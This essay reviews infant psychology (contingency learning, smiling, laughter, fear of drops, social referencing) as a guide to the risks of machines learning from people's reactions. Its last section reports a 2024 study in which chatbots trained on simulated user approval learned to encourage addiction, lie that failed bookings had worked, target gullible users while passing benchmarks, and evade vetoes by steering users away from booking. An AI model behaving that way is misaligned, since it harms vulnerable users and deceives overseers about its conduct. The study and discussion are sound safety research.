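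Tcaci Popescu and colleagues then tried a different device. Each six-month-old wore two bracelets, which lit up and played tones for half a second whenever one particular arm moved sharply enough. The threshold started low and rose in steps. This time the babies' behaviour reflected the link between the movement and the effect within the first minute. The researchers had changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which helped, but babies seem to notice some kinds of response much more readily than others. They may notice a sudden effect within reach more readily than a gentle one on a distant screen.

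Researchers also disagree about what the extra kicking means. In 2018 Lorijn Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated the experiment with a "babybot", a program that had no representation of cause and effect. Simple reinforcement was enough to make it move more, especially the connected limb. So the kicking alone does not show that a baby understands it is moving the mobile. This matters a good deal for theories of the infant mind, but less for a machine that learns from babies, because the baby's behaviour changes either way.

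The most recent test comes from Tajikistan, where many babies spend 18 to 22 hours a day in a gahvora, a cradle that binds the limbs, torso and head. Karasik, Robinson and Dodojonova (2026), in *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, tested 26 of these babies at three months old, on a blanket at home. Only 14 (53.8%) met the usual criterion for learning, compared with 80–90% in North American samples. The abstract states that all the infants learned, but that is true at most of the group average. By the end of acquisition the babies kicked on average 3.9 times as often as at baseline, but individual ratios ranged from 0 to 25, so a few babies with very large increases account for much of that average. Better evidence of learning is that, as the session went on, the babies came to kick more with the tethered leg than with the free one.

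Karasik and colleagues also recorded the babies' voices. When kicks stopped moving the mobile, whimpering, fussing and crying rose suddenly and sharply. The researchers take the suddenness as a sign of frustration rather than tiredness, though they accept that only a control group could rule tiredness out. The study cannot show that the babies enjoyed being in control, because it grouped happy sounds with neutral ones.

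### Smiling at a mobile that responds

John Watson and Craig Ramey's 1972 study is the classic report of infants' pleasure. *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers* (Cushing, 1987) describes how two-month-olds in the study had a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Some babies could make it turn, others had one that turned by itself, and a third group had one that stayed still. Mothers whose babies controlled the mobile reported a lot of smiling, cooing and laughing. Two of these mothers said their babies gave their first broad smiles and coos to the mobile, and began smiling and cooing that way at their parents a few days later.

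A later paper, *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy*, describes a severely delayed eight-month-old who learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow. While learning this, she began to smile at the mobile and at her mother. She had not smiled at either before.

The evidence above comes from mothers' recollections and a single case. Rovee-Collier and Capatides (1979), whose work Cushing also describes, counted smiles directly. They alternately showed ten babies a mobile that moved when the baby kicked and one that did not. Five babies smiled or cooed at the responsive mobile, and none did at the other. Babies cried only with the unresponsive one.

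Watson's explanation was that babies use contingency to identify other people. In the *SRCD Oral History Interview*, Watson told Markson (2004) that babies take an object that responds to them to be a social object, and then smile and coo at it. On this view, a mobile gets smiles because it responds to the baby as a parent does. Watson conceded that the theory would be partly wrong if newer findings held up, because babies also seem able to recognise people by sight and sound, but still thought that they needed responsiveness to confirm the identification.

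Cushing doubted that control was what pleased the babies. In the experiment by Rovee-Collier and Capatides, the responsive mobile moved and the unresponsive one stayed still, so the babies may have been smiling at movement. Even a mobile that turns by itself is a poor comparison, because it usually turns regularly, while one driven by kicks moves in irregular bursts. Babies pay more attention to irregular movement even when they have no control over it. A fairer test would show each baby a replay of the movements another baby had produced.

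In a different test, Cushing let children aged 12 to 51 months choose between a panel that changed cartoon slides when pressed and one where the slides changed regardless. The children showed no preference. Cushing lists several possible reasons, including that they may not have noticed the difference between the panels. They were also much older than Watson's babies. Even so, the result makes the evidence that infants smile at control itself weaker than the early reports suggest. The idea is plausible and fits several kinds of observation, but the experiments have not cleanly separated control from movement.

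### Mirrors, parents and imperfect control

A contingency can be strong or weak. Watson proposed that babies judge it by keeping track of two probabilities:

P(effect soon after | action)
P(action just before | effect)

Suppose a baby coos 20 times and her father answers 16 of the coos. The first probability is 16/20, or 0.8. If he also speaks four times unprompted, then 16 of the 20 times he speaks come just after a coo, so the second probability is also 0.8. For a mirror, both are 1, because the reflection moves whenever the baby does and never otherwise. A musical toy on a timer might happen to play after only four of the 20 coos, which makes the first probability 0.2.

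Watson thought that very young babies look for perfect contingencies, which teach them about their own bodies, and that at around three months they switch to the high but imperfect contingencies that other people provide. Beier and Carey (2013) trace the idea through Watson's papers of the 1970s to a chapter by Gergely and Watson (1999), *Early social-emotional development*.

For *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) sat five-month-olds in front of two screens. One screen showed the baby's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another baby's legs. The babies spent 65% of their looking time on the other baby, and 16 of the 20 preferred that screen. The result was almost the same when a bib hid the babies' real legs. Three-month-olds had no significant preference as a group, although individual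 babies tended to stare at one screen or the other.

This fits a loss of interest in perfect contingency, but it does not show that babies are attracted to imperfect contingency, because the recorded legs did not respond to the baby at all. *Self or (M)other* complicates the account further with evidence that babies prefer perfectly matched sight and touch when their mother is present. A person stroking a baby by hand cannot match a video perfectly, so these babies may have been enjoying imperfect contingency instead. *Self or (M)other* argues in response that children as old as nine can experience a sight and a touch 1.2 seconds apart as simultaneous, so a baby would hardly notice small errors.

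Either way, a machine would not need to be very precise. If Watson was right, a six-month-old would find a robot that answered four coos out of five more attractive than one that answered every coo. Even if he was wrong, a robot that answered a few tenths of a second late might still seem perfectly responsive.

Bahrick and Watson also mention an experiment by Tiffany Field in which three-month-olds looked more at their own reflection but smiled and vocalised more at another baby. Looking and smiling therefore measure different things. A machine rewarded for attention would have learned to show infants their own reflection, whereas rewarding it for smiles would have taught it to act like another baby.

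Babies' smiles depend on how an adult responds to them as well as when. In *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants*, Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues (2020) had an experimenter sit with each of 16 babies. In one condition she copied everything the baby did, and in another she promptly answered each action with something unrelated, such as waving or tapping her face. The babies smiled more when she copied them. Sauciuc and colleagues write that copying gives a baby control over what the adult does, in addition to the control over when she acts that any prompt response gives. The babies smiled less when the experimenter copied their movements silently and with a blank face.

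Earlier experiments with three-month-olds, however, found that babies smiled less when their mothers copied them than during normal play. So giving babies more control does not always make them smile more, and ordinary play with a parent may offer things that pure responsiveness lacks.

### What makes babies laugh

Laughter starts later than smiling and has more varied causes. In 1972 Alan Sroufe and Jane Wunsch had mothers try games and antics on babies in their first year. The younger babies laughed mainly at vigorous touch and at sounds. Babies nearing their first birthday laughed more at things they saw and at people acting absurdly, such as their mother sucking on their bottle.

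In *The Early Humor Survey (EHS)*, Hoicka, Soy Telli and colleagues (2021) asked parents of children aged from one month to just under four years which of 20 kinds of humour their children enjoyed. They then estimated the age at which a given share of children would enjoy each kind. Some of the kinds that are relevant to safety are below.

| Kind of humour | Half of children enjoy it by | Three-quarters enjoy it by |
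| --- | --- | --- |
| Chasing | 4 months | 16 months |
| Misusing objects | 8 months | 17 months |
| Scaring people, for example by jumping out | 16 months | 35 months |
| Aggressive acts, such as throwing things or pushing | 31 months | Not by 47 months |

The ages are rough estimates, since the same calculation implies that three-quarters of children enjoy peekaboo at one month old, which is hard to believe. When Hoicka and colleagues compared the survey with a humour experiment on 84 children, the two sets of scores agreed only because both rose with age. The examples of misused objects were also harmless, such as a cup on someone's head. But a child who laughs at a misused object has no obvious reason to stop laughing when the object is dangerous, such as a kettle.

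Some laughter does not indicate enjoyment. *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (Kilteni, 2025) reports a study of 84 people in which 32% enjoyed being tickled, 32% were neutral and 34% did not enjoy it. People who dislike being tickled can still laugh. Tickling laughter differs from joyful laughter in its sound and in the accompanying brain activity, and some researchers compare it to crying while cutting an onion. Babies cannot say whether they enjoy being tickled, but they alternate between seeking contact and avoiding it, and prolonged tickling can turn their laughter into crying.

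Kilteni suggests that tickling is probably the earliest trigger of laughter, so a robot that counted laughs and could touch a baby would probably soon discover it. The robot might not need to seem human. In one experiment, people laughed just as much when they believed a machine was tickling them, although a person was doing it and the supposed machine looked like a hand. A robot could in principle learn to distinguish laughter caused by tickling from other laughter, but one rewarded only for the number of laughs would be rewarded for both.

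Laughter also depends on who else is in the room. Scott, Cai and Billing (2022), in *Robert Provine*, cite a finding that three- and four-year-olds were eight times more likely to laugh at something funny with other children present than alone. Babies, in contrast, do not catch laughter from others. If an older sibling tends to come home when the robot plays with a lamp, the robot may attribute laughter to the lamp when the sibling's presence caused it.

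### What a machine would learn from the smiles

One inference from these experiments is that if babies smile at being in control, a machine that adapts to their smiles will learn to be responsive, but it will not learn from the smiles which responses are dangerous.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a baby's chance of smiling is 0.1 + 0.5c, where c is the share of the baby's kicks that a robot answers. A robot that sings on a timer answers 20% of kicks by accident, so the chance is 0.2. If it flashes a soft light or tugs on the cord of a table lamp after 80% of kicks, the chance is 0.5 in either case. Training would favour flashing the light and tugging the cord equally, and both over singing.

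This case resembles the frayed cable, but the lamp would get a better reaction if it also made a better toy. A swinging lamp moves further when the robot pulls harder, as a mobile does when a baby kicks harder. If babies respond best to sudden effects within their reach, as the bracelet experiment hints, the most rewarding objects will often be ones that can fall on them.

Babies may also be learning how to get their partner to respond. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Paul Ruvolo, Daniel Messinger and Javier Movellan (2015) used control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, to find which goals would best explain when mothers and babies smiled at each other. By four months, mothers timed their smiles to maximise the time both were smiling. The babies' timing best fitted the goal of having the mother smile while they did not. When the researchers programmed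 a child-like robot with the babies' timing, it also got adults to do most of the smiling.

A baby may therefore smile to get a result, and a machine that treats every smile as approval of its last action would misread some of them. If the machine responds only to smiles, it gives the baby another reason to smile.

### Two learners that reward each other

In the mobile experiments only the baby learns, because the ribbon works the same way throughout. With a robot that learns from smiles, both learn. The baby smiles, perhaps by chance, and the robot happens to spin. The spin rewards the baby, who smiles at the robot more. The extra smiles reward the robot, which spins more reliably when the baby smiles. This gives the baby better control over the robot, which rewards smiling further.

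A very simple model shows how quickly this could build up. Let s be the chance that the baby smiles at a given moment and r the chance that the robot answers a smile. After each session,

new s = s + 0.2 × r × (1 − s)
new r = r + 0.2 × s × (1 − r)

The baby's smiling grows faster the more reliably the robot answers, and the robot's answering grows faster the more the baby smiles. If both start at 10%, they reach about 43% after ten sessions and 85% after 20. If the robot does not learn and keeps answering 10% of smiles, the baby's smiling reaches only 40% after 20 sessions. The learning rate of 0.2 is arbitrary. Neither equation has a term for harm, so the growth would be the same whether the robot was spinning on a rug or at the top of the stairs.

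The first equation is less certain than the second. It assumes that babies smile more when smiling is rewarded, just as they kick more when kicking is rewarded, and the mixed findings on copying give reason to doubt this. Babies also get bored, though a responsive robot might hold their interest longer than an ordinary toy. In an experiment Cushing describes, babies who had tired of watching a moving mobile looked at it again once their kicks controlled it, but they may have been reacting partly to the change from regular to irregular movement.

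Stopping the loop could upset a baby. DeCasper and Carstens (1981), whose work Cushing also reviews, found that babies fussed and cried at sounds they could not control only if they had controlled them before. The Tajik babies reacted similarly when their kicks stopped working. So a baby may well cry when a parent switches off a robot because it has moved too close to the stairs.

Parents and babies also form a loop of this kind, and it is mostly good. Parents repeat what makes a baby smile, and the baby learns that smiling gets them to do it again. But a parent who notices that stairs are close by will stop the game even if the baby is delighted, because the baby's smile is only one thing the parent cares about.

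## How well children and other users recognise danger

By the age of one, many babies refuse to crawl over a steep drop, even when adults on the far side hold out toys. Psychologists have studied this caution for more than 60 years and found that it applies only in a narrow range of situations and is hard to detect from a baby's face and voice.

### The visual cliff

The classic test of whether babies avoid a drop is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk introduced in 1960. A sheet of safety glass runs across a table and out over a deep drop, so a baby sees an edge but cannot fall. A parent on the far side coaxes the baby to cross. As *The role of locomotion in psychological development* recounts, Gibson and Walk concluded that babies avoid drop-offs as soon as they are old enough to test, and many psychologists took this caution to be innate.

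Mothers report that babies who have recently begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed, a changing table or even a staircase unless someone stops them. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992) attributes babies' later wariness of heights to practice at moving around. Among babies of the same age, those with more practice were warier, and time in a wheeled baby walker also produced wariness. One baby with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness for as long as he had no experience of moving himself.

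*Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) describes other experiments in which experienced crawlers were instead more willing to cross the cliff than beginners were. The glass may be part of the reason, because it looks dangerous but feels solid, and babies become less wary of it after repeated encounters. In a sense they are learning correctly, since this particular cliff is safe.

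### Learning about edges twice

Karen Adolph, a psychologist at New York University, tested babies without the glass and had an experimenter catch any who fell. For *Specificity of Learning*, she put nine-month-olds at the edge of a gap. They did not reach across gaps that were too wide for them when they were sitting, a posture they knew well, but they reached and fell in when they were crawling, which was newer.

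Adolph and colleagues then tested 51 babies aged 12 months on a carpeted walkway that tilted from 0° to 50°. Twenty-six could only crawl, and had done so for about three and a half months. The other 25 had crawled for nearly as long but had walked for little more than a month. The researchers first found the steepest slope each baby could manage, which averaged about 20° for the crawlers and 12° for the walkers. They then tried each baby on easier and harder slopes, with the mother encouraging the baby to come down on some trials and discouraging it on others.

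| Share of trials | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried a slope 10° too steep for them | 15% | 75% |
| Made unhappy sounds on that slope | 25% | 2% |
| Tried the 50° slope | 2% | 58% |

No baby succeeded on a slope 10° beyond its limit, so every attempt there was a mistake. The babies in both groups were the same age and could see the slope, but the groups differed in how long they had used the posture they were in.

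An earlier study by Adolph followed babies from their first weeks of crawling. At first they went headlong down steep slopes, but over some weeks they learned to slide down them or stay at the top. When they started to walk, they began falling again on slopes they had learned to avoid. Some alternated within a single session, refusing a 36° slope on hands and knees and then stepping off the top of it on foot.

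This would be a problem for a machine that learns about one child. A robot that has seen a baby stop at the top of the stairs fifty times could reasonably predict that she will stop again, but it could be badly wrong in the week she begins to walk.

### Faces and voices at the edge

The unhappy sounds in the table are close to what a reaction reward would measure. Crawlers made them about 12 times as often as walkers on the slope that was too steep, although crawlers were only a fifth as likely to try going down it. The babies who were about to fall hardly complained. Some of the crawlers' complaints may have been frustration at being stuck at the top. Across both groups, babies avoided going down on 79% of the trials in which they looked or sounded unhappy. So most penalties for unhappy reactions would come from babies who were already protecting themselves.

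Facial expressions were not much more informative. Adolph and colleagues recorded positive or neutral expressions on 93% of trials, with no difference between safe and risky slopes. Negative expressions appeared on about 6% of trials overall, but on 15% of trials on the steepest slope (50°). Expressions therefore track danger a little, but a system that relied on them would still have missed the danger on about 85% of trials on that slope.

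The coders put broad smiles and blank faces in the same category, so the 93% does not show that the babies were enjoying themselves. The coders also agreed only moderately about when to use that category. The difference between a smile and a blank face matters a good deal for a reward that counts smiles, and these data cannot show how often the babies smiled.

Babies can avoid a drop without looking frightened. In *Fear of Heights in Infants?*, Adolph, Kretch and LoBue argue that researchers have confused avoidance with fear. They think babies stay back because they perceive that their bodies and skills are not capable of the descent, just as an adult might decline to jump a wide stream without being afraid of streams.

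A later review by LoBue and Adolph goes further, according to Child & Family Blog's summary, *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* (2020). Babies at an edge spend most of their time peering over and exploring with their hands and feet. Their expressions are mostly positive or neutral, and many seem to be having fun. The summary also claims that babies do not react more negatively to a wider gap or a longer fall, which is somewhat stronger than the slope results support. Babies also press their faces against tanks of snakes and spiders and reach out to touch pictures of them. A robot rewarded for holding a baby's attention might therefore earn a high reward by bringing the baby a spider.

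Better face-reading software would not necessarily solve this. *Emotional Facial Expressions in Infancy* (Camras and Shutter, 2010) reviews tests in which adults named the emotion in photographs of babies. Adults did well with joy, surprise and interest. But in one set of 16 photographs that experts had classed as showing particular negative emotions, more than 60% of judges chose the expected emotion for only one. Two expert coding systems agreed on three of 19 negative expressions. Developers usually train such software on labels that people supply, and labels like these would make it hard to build a dependable detector of fear in babies. When judges could also see a baby's body and hear its voice, they tended to perceive general distress, which may be more realistic to measure.

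### The chance of a fall and the length of it

Toddlers may consider how likely a harm is without considering how severe it would be. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Kretch and Adolph (2013) in which 14-month-olds decided whether to cross bridges over drops of different heights. The toddlers' caution depended on how likely they were to fall, not how far they would fall. Kretch and Adolph accept that a wider range of heights might have given a different result, and ask how infants could know that a longer fall means a harder landing.

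Falls during the game on the edge of the sofa are rare but serious, which is the kind of danger such a child would miss.

Yet babies of about the same age seem to know something about deep drops when they watch a character face them. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed cartoons to 104 babies aged 12 to 15 months. In one experiment, the babies first saw a ball roll into three trenches. It survived the shallow one, broke into five pieces in the medium one and shattered into 100 in the deep one. Then, to reach one goal, a character jumped a shallow trench but refused a medium one. To reach another goal, it jumped a medium trench but refused a deep one. The jumps were identical and never failed, so the babies could tell which goal the character valued more only from the depth of the trenches.

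The babies worked out which goal the character preferred. In the other experiments, they expected it to choose the less dangerous route. Researchers infer such expectations from how long babies look, assuming that babies look longer at what surprises them. Another 102 babies, aged ten months, did not succeed consistently on the same tasks.

These findings are compatible with the bridge experiment, though there is a slight tension between them. A baby doesn't have to keep her balance to watch a cartoon, and she may expect others to avoid a deep trench before depth affects where she puts her own feet. Researchers can also detect this expectation from looking times only by averaging over many babies. A home robot that sees one baby laugh would learn nothing about whether she has this expectation.

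### Checking with a parent

Babies can also make up for their inexperience by looking to someone more experienced. In social referencing, which appears between about seven and ten months, they use another person's emotional expression to decide how to act in an unclear situation. The best-known demonstration is a 1985 study by James Sorce and colleagues, who set the visual cliff to an apparent drop of 30 cm, a height at which babies in pilot work had paused and looked to their mothers.

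Each mother stood on the far side while her 12-month-old crawled towards her and a toy. When the baby neared the edge, the mother silently made the facial expression the researchers had assigned her. When she looked happy, 74% of the babies crossed. When she looked afraid, none of the 17 did. According to a textbook from Open Oregon, 6% crossed when she looked angry, 33% when she looked sad, and about 75% when she looked interested.

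Babies do not always check a parent's reaction before crossing a drop. *Visual Cliff Experiment*, a University of Washington teaching page from I-LABS, reports that when researchers reduced the drop to a few centimetres, nearly three-quarters of babies never looked at the parent, and those who looked and saw fear crossed anyway.

*Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) raises several objections to the study by Sorce and colleagues. A real 30 cm drop is plainly too much for most 12-month-old crawlers, whose limits range from 6 to 23 cm, so the situation was probably not ambiguous to them. Each baby had only one trial. Many babies did not look at their mothers before crossing, and 40% dropped out, perhaps because a silent, frozen face is upsetting in itself.

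The most damaging objection is that 11 of the 17 babies in the fear group moved out over the brink, onto the glass, before turning back. At a real edge, they would have fallen before their mothers' frightened faces could stop them.

### A mother's warning at a real drop

Karasik and her co-authors therefore used a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 cm, with an experimenter ready to catch the baby. They tested 30 babies: 11 experienced crawlers and 10 new walkers, all aged 12 months, and 9 experienced walkers aged 18 months. The highest drop a baby could manage averaged 12 cm for the crawlers, 5 cm for the new walkers and 16 cm for the experienced walkers. Mothers then encouraged their babies in one block of trials and discouraged them in another, using whatever words, gestures and facial expressions came naturally. They gave this encouragement or discouragement at the start of each trial,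 whether or not the baby had looked at them.

The 18-month-olds used their mothers' advice most selectively. They followed it on drops at the limit of their ability, where they had reason to be unsure, and ignored it on drops that were clearly safe or clearly too high. The experienced crawlers also followed it on safe drops, and rarely attempted a drop that was too high.

The new walkers, by contrast, tried to walk off the 90 cm drop, which was higher than they were tall, on 45% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30% when their mothers told them not to. On drops only 6 cm beyond their limit, they tried on 55% of trials with encouragement and 64% with discouragement. The second difference is probably due to chance, since ten babies contributed only one or two trials each per condition, but there is no sign that the warning helped at that height.

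Babies in every group hesitated nearly twice as long when their mothers discouraged them, so they had noticed the advice. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers do not realise that they don't know what to do, so they do not use advice when they most need it. Experienced walkers apparently do realise when they don't know what to do. In earlier work, 18-month-olds wearing slippery Teflon-soled shoes followed their mothers' advice even on shallow slopes that they would normally have judged for themselves.

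This has some bearing on designs in which a system asks for help, or waits for a child to seek it, when a situation looks risky. Such designs work only if someone involved can tell that the situation is unclear, and the new walkers could not.

### Information or comfort?

Psychologists disagree about whether babies look at an adult to find out if something is safe or because they are upset and want reassurance. *Determining the Function of Social Referencing* (Ehli, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to tell the two motives apart. A baby who wants information should prefer to look at whoever seems to know most, and should look less when a threat is obvious, because there is less to find out. A baby who wants comfort should prefer a familiar person and look more as the threat grows.

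The evidence is split on whether babies look at adults for information or for comfort. Most studies find that babies look more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their own mother, which favours information. But the mother is usually close enough to touch, so a baby may get comfort from her without looking. The few studies that varied the threat favour comfort, because babies looked at adults more when a cliff was steeper and after a toy dog had barked. Ehli and colleagues think the purpose of looking may change as a situation becomes more threatening, though as of 2020 no study had varied familiarity and threat together.

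Either answer would be a problem for a robot that learns from a baby's attention. If babies look to others for information, a baby might take a robot's cheerful tune as a sign that the object in its gripper is safe. If they look for comfort, a frightened baby might look at the robot more, and a robot that counts eye contact as engagement would get more reward for frightening her. Both possibilities are extrapolations, because these studies observed babies with mothers and experimenters, not robots.

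An adult's reaction can also change where a baby looks without changing what the baby touches. Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, showed 54 one-year-olds videos of an actor putting toys in a box. The actor's face was out of shot, but she moved one toy as if happy and another as if disgusted or afraid. When the babies were then given the real toys, they looked longer at the one from the happy video. But they touched both for equal lengths of time and were equally likely to reach for either first.

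Babies respond better to stronger signals from adults. In an earlier experiment that used faces and voices, 12-month-olds avoided a toy that an actor had reacted to negatively, but 10-month-olds did not. A baby who has noticed that an adult dislikes something may still pick it up.

### Dangers that nobody can feel out

A baby can learn about slopes and drops by exploring them. The babies Adolph studied rubbed the slope with their hands, rocked at the edge and tried out other positions, and after touching a slope they were more likely to avoid it or slide down. A child cannot safely explore many household dangers, such as drain cleaner or an electric socket, and she learns nothing about either from months of crawling.

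Children rely largely on what others tell or show them about such things. Child & Family Blog cites evidence that 89% of intense fears in preschool children come from threatening things they heard from parents or friends, or from something they saw in the media. These fears are not accurate judgements of risk, and a preschooler could easily learn to fear spiders without learning anything about drain cleaner. But if fear depends this heavily on what children have heard or seen, two children of the same age may react very differently to the same object, and a reward based on their reactions would partly measure what their families had talked about.

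### What parents and carers miss

Real adults recognise danger less reliably than the well-informed adult in the earlier worked examples. Vane, Fullerton and Sapién (2021), in *Identification of household dangers by parents from adult versus child visual perspective*, showed 106 parents videos of a bedroom and a kitchen, filmed at either an adult's or a child's height. Parents named a median of three dangers in the bedroom from either height, but in the kitchen they named three from an adult's height and four from a child's. The lower view helped parents who already knew what to worry about, so at least some of the dangers they missed from an adult's height were ones they had not seen.

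Other gaps are in knowledge. For *Perception and awareness of unintentional childhood injuries among primary caregivers of children*, researchers in Vellore, South India, showed 302 carers pictures of risky scenes. They recorded whether each carer recognised the hazard and, if so, whether they knew how to prevent the injury. Three of the scenes show the range of results.

| Scene | Recognised the hazard | Also knew how to prevent the injury |
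| --- | --- | --- |
| Toddler climbing stairs alone | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Infant playing with a plastic bag | 75.5% | 62.9% |
| Barefoot child riding sideways on a bicycle, no helmet | 65.6% | 40.3% |

Even more of the carers, 97.2%, recognised the danger of small children climbing trees, and 91.2% recognised the danger of infants playing with household chemicals. The same adults judged every situation, so age cannot explain the differences. Nearly everyone has seen somebody fall, but a plastic bag gives no warning, and a bicycle ride like the one in the picture may be an everyday sight. A quarter of these carers might not have objected to a robot amusing a baby with a plastic bag.

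Adults outside their own field are presumably in a similar position, like the evaluator in Lang and Forré's example who read the code and missed the security flaw. People with dementia or delusions may misjudge danger for other reasons, and results from healthy babies and carers are a poor basis for predicting which dangers these people will miss.

A minimum age on a toy's box is therefore weak evidence of whether its user's reactions are safe to learn from. At 12 months, a baby who has crawled for a while may judge a steep slope well when crawling but very badly when walking. Her mother may be excellent at recognising the danger of stairs but still be wrong about the bag.

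## Experiments that train language models on simulated users

People differ in which dangers they can judge, so a system that serves many people could earn more reward by treating them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to do this. They trained the chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful replies.

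### How the training worked

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, such as a message from someone tempted to gamble again. The Llama model replied, and a third model predicted how the user would rate the reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 gave a reward of 8.4.

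The simulated users were bad at giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks sparingly, so the researchers derived the marks from the ratings. In a batch of 160 conversations, the ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs down. The researchers then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The retrained chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising. The chatbot could discover harmful replies only through random variation in its own answers.

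### What the chatbots learned

Williams and colleagues built four settings. At first, all the users were gameable, meaning that harmful means could win their approval.

| Setting | What wins approval | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | No mention of an error | To lie that a failed booking had worked, or to steer the user away from booking |
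| Advice on actions | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked about taking medicines from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

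The therapy users are like the child on the blanket ride, because they want the harmful thing. The booking users are more like the child who cannot see the frayed cable, because they never see that the booking tool has failed and so cannot rate the chatbot lower for hiding it. This trick was easy for the chatbot to find because its standing instructions included a note that a user would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

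In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something for the first time, such as smoking or online bingo. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues describe this setup as unrealistic, along with a booking tool that always fails. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

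### When only 2% of users are gameable

Most people who talk to a therapy chatbot presumably don't want encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable users and others. In conversations about overspending, for example, the gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to spend, and the others wanted it to tell them not to. The chatbot saw short notes about each user, but not what the user wanted. The notes on gameable users included a trait such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot.

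Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers illustrated the difference by showing how a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users responded to two versions of one man. He had been off methamphetamine for three days, was exhausted at work and was thinking of taking more. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

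Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and responsible advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and responsible advice 8. With these made-up ratings, a model scores highest by encouraging gameable users and giving everyone else responsible advice.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
| --- | --- |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
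| Encourages gameable users only | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.1, so a company that watched average satisfaction would barely notice it. But a method that trains on the extremes can give rare users a lot of influence. If the company ranked all these conversations together, encouragement to a gameable user would rank highest and responsible advice to the same user lowest, so both would be likely to enter the training data.

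In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues replaced the notes about gullibility with the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullibility notes, perhaps because a label such as "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

They also gave both groups identical openings, so that the chatbot could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. With the ratings above, encouragement earns a higher rating on average than good advice whenever the chance that a user is gameable exceeds about 55%, so a chatbot that cannot reliably tell the groups apart will sometimes harm people who would have preferred good advice.

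### Why the usual tests missed it

Developers often check a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one, the model answered quiz questions that included the user's guess, and in the other, it commented on work the user claimed to like or dislike. A third test counted how often the model completed unfinished sentences with toxic text.

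The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model. An average score hides this kind of harm because at most about 2% of the chatbot's conversations would be harmful. A benchmark may elicit no harmful responses at all, since its questions lack the notes that trigger them.

Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users also often scored normally, so rarity does not fully explain the results. A chatbot can politely encourage someone to steal without agreeing with a wrong quiz answer, so these tests were measuring something else. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, but an outside evaluator usually has no access to those conversations, and another language model checking the replies can miss the subtler cases.

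### Safety data, vetoes and hindsight

To keep teaching the chatbot good behaviour while it learned from users, Williams and colleagues mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. Harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell, but benchmark scores improved, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

They then tried four versions of a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, vetoed harmful conversations before training. In the simplest, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, and the researchers discarded the conversation if they were. In another, it judged the replies against a long list of written principles. In a third, it rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2. In the last, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

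Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy talk and politics settings, they removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the advice and booking settings, the veto model often failed to recognise subtle steering.

The booking result surprised the researchers most. They had shown the veto model the failed bookings and told it that hiding an error counts as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had worked, but it learned to talk users out of booking. In one example, a user planning a trip to Bali said they were worried about temple monkeys, and the flight search failed. A chatbot trained with vetoes wrote in its private notes that it would suggest dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Such a suggestion avoided mentioning the error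 and was harder to object to than a lie.

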